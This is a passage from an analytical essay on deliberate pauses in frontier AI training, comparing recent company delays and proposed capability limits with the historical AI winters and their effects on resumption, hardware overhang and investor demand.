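At the start of December 2026, OpenAI had resumed frontier training and Anthropic was still waiting to begin its next large run. These pauses were too short to show whether an overhang would form. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows only about 5% in 11 days (5^(11/365) = 1.05) and about 20% in six weeks. Differences that small would be hard to detect in the next model's abilities.

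These pauses show that companies can stop and restart quickly when they keep their staff and equipment. They are weaker evidence about how much stopping sets a company back. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively, but OpenAI gave no figure that outsiders could check. Anthropic's delay might not affect its products until well into 2027.

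### Calls for a slower pace

Neither company wants to stop entirely. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slower improvement so that safety work could keep up, and predicted that progress "will still seem fast". Amodei's position is the clearest recent version of ordinary resumption with time gained, though he wants a continued slower pace rather than a full halt and restart. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his second essay called stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to develop advanced AI first.

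In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argued that the danger depends on how carefully developers build AI and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. He proposed that American law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

A rough calculation shows how much these waits might slow development. Suppose a company completes a new frontier model every 120 days, and work on the next one cannot begin until the wait is over:

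- 14-day wait: 120 / 134, or about 10% slower
- 60-day wait: 120 / 180, or about 33% slower
- 90-day wait: 120 / 210, or about 43% slower

The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. The effect would grow if AI systems took over more of the research. Repeated short waits also leave little time for hardware to accumulate, so they avoid most of the overhang problem.

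OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI could exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before moving to the next level, starting with people's ability to monitor and understand what a model was doing. Altman and Brockman said they would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control, according to UA.News. If nobody found adequate safeguards, the limits would amount to an indefinite pause above a certain level, but the two expect to raise them as safety methods improve.

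A system that stops companies at capability limits needs a measure of intelligence. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki admitted that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Amodei also prefers limits on capability to limits on computing power, but he left the thresholds to a qualified agency. Until someone sets them, a company that stopped at a limit would not know exactly what it had to do to continue.

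Rival companies may not be free to agree on a pause, because competition law could treat a joint slowdown as a cartel. OpenAI has asked legislators whether a joint slowdown would be legal. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race in which drivers slow down behind a safety car, but noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. A law could remove the legal risk and would also bind companies that did not want to slow down.

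Some supporters of caution doubt that voluntary measures are enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. On that view, a few weeks' delay at one company does little good unless its competitors also slow down.

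### How a pause differs from a winter

The AI winters lasted far longer than the company pauses, but they differed from a deliberate pause in several ways that affect how research resumes. The table compares the winters with a hypothetical two-year ban, agreed by the main AI powers, on training more capable models.

| | AI winters | Two-year ban on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Disappointment with results, military priorities and failed products | Fear that AI is becoming too capable to control |
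| Breadth | Uneven; other countries, companies and subjects continued | All large training runs in the countries that signed |
| Demand | Weak among the sponsors and customers who withdrew | Strong; companies and investors would be waiting to resume |
| Hardware | Kept improving for other customers | Would probably improve, but more slowly if AI companies bought fewer chips |
| Stored model weights | Few of any value; programs depended on hand-written rules and particular machines | Companies would keep working copies of their best models |
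| Location of skilled staff | Universities, companies, other countries and related subjects | Mostly a few companies, perhaps in safety or product work |
| Legal force | Almost none; anyone with money could continue | Binding, with penalties |
| End condition | None; money returned when sponsors saw new uses | A date, a safety test or a political decision |

The difference in investor demand may matter most. In 1988 an AI start-up could legally train any model but would have struggled to find an investor. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, 11 days before Amodei announced the delay. If a ban ended while investors were this enthusiastic, companies could buy chips and hire staff much faster than AI laboratories could in the 1990s. A long ban might reduce that enthusiasm, as Heninger expects, but a two-year ban with a fixed end date probably would not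 eliminate it.

Stored weights would also help, because a company can copy a model's weights exactly and run the model again years later. The people who revived ELIZA, by contrast, had to type in code from a faded printout and replace missing functions. A company restarting in 2029 could begin with a working model from 2027 and use it to help write code and plan experiments. But the weights do not record everything the staff learned about running a large training job, such as which early problems to ignore and which ones should make them stop the run.

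Theft of model weights is also a problem during a pause, because a stolen copy of the best existing model keeps its value for longer if nobody is allowed to train a stronger one. Anthropic says it has moved sensitive models to isolated clusters to make theft harder, and that protection would have to last throughout a two-year pause.

### Which predictions the winters can test

The AI winters provide little evidence about a hardware overhang. Between 1987 and 1999, the computing power that a fixed budget could buy grew several hundred to a few thousand times, far more than in any version of the two-year pause. Chess ratings did not jump suddenly at the end, but chess programmers had used better computers as they became available. Other AI researchers did the same after 1990, so there was no large stock of unused computing power to draw on in a restart.

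Neural networks came closer to an overhang. Most of the field neglected them for years while computing became much cheaper, and then AlexNet, running on graphics processors, easily won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Old methods can therefore improve suddenly when they are run on better hardware. Heninger would not count this as an overhang, because no outside authority had stopped the work. Hardware was also only part of the reason for the jump, since AlexNet needed large collections of images that the field had previously lacked.

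The winters are better evidence on ordinary resumption. Carnegie Mellon's vehicle group could use new money quickly because it had kept its team. The Texas translation project is the closest match in length, since its interruption also lasted two years. These cases suggest that a research group can still work after a two-year interruption. But both groups returned to a field where others had kept working, and neither had to restart anything as large as a modern training run. A ban covering every leading laboratory would remove the outside help that eased several of the earlier recoveries.

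The AI winters are not evidence of whether governments would lift a ban, because no government had banned the research. American machine translation shows that a field can lose its public funding for about 20 years, apart from an occasional grant, even when no law forbids the research. Few people were pressing the government to restore that funding. After a two-year ban on frontier training, however, some of the world's richest companies would demand permission to resume, and the people who had campaigned for the ban would ask for proof that resuming was safe.
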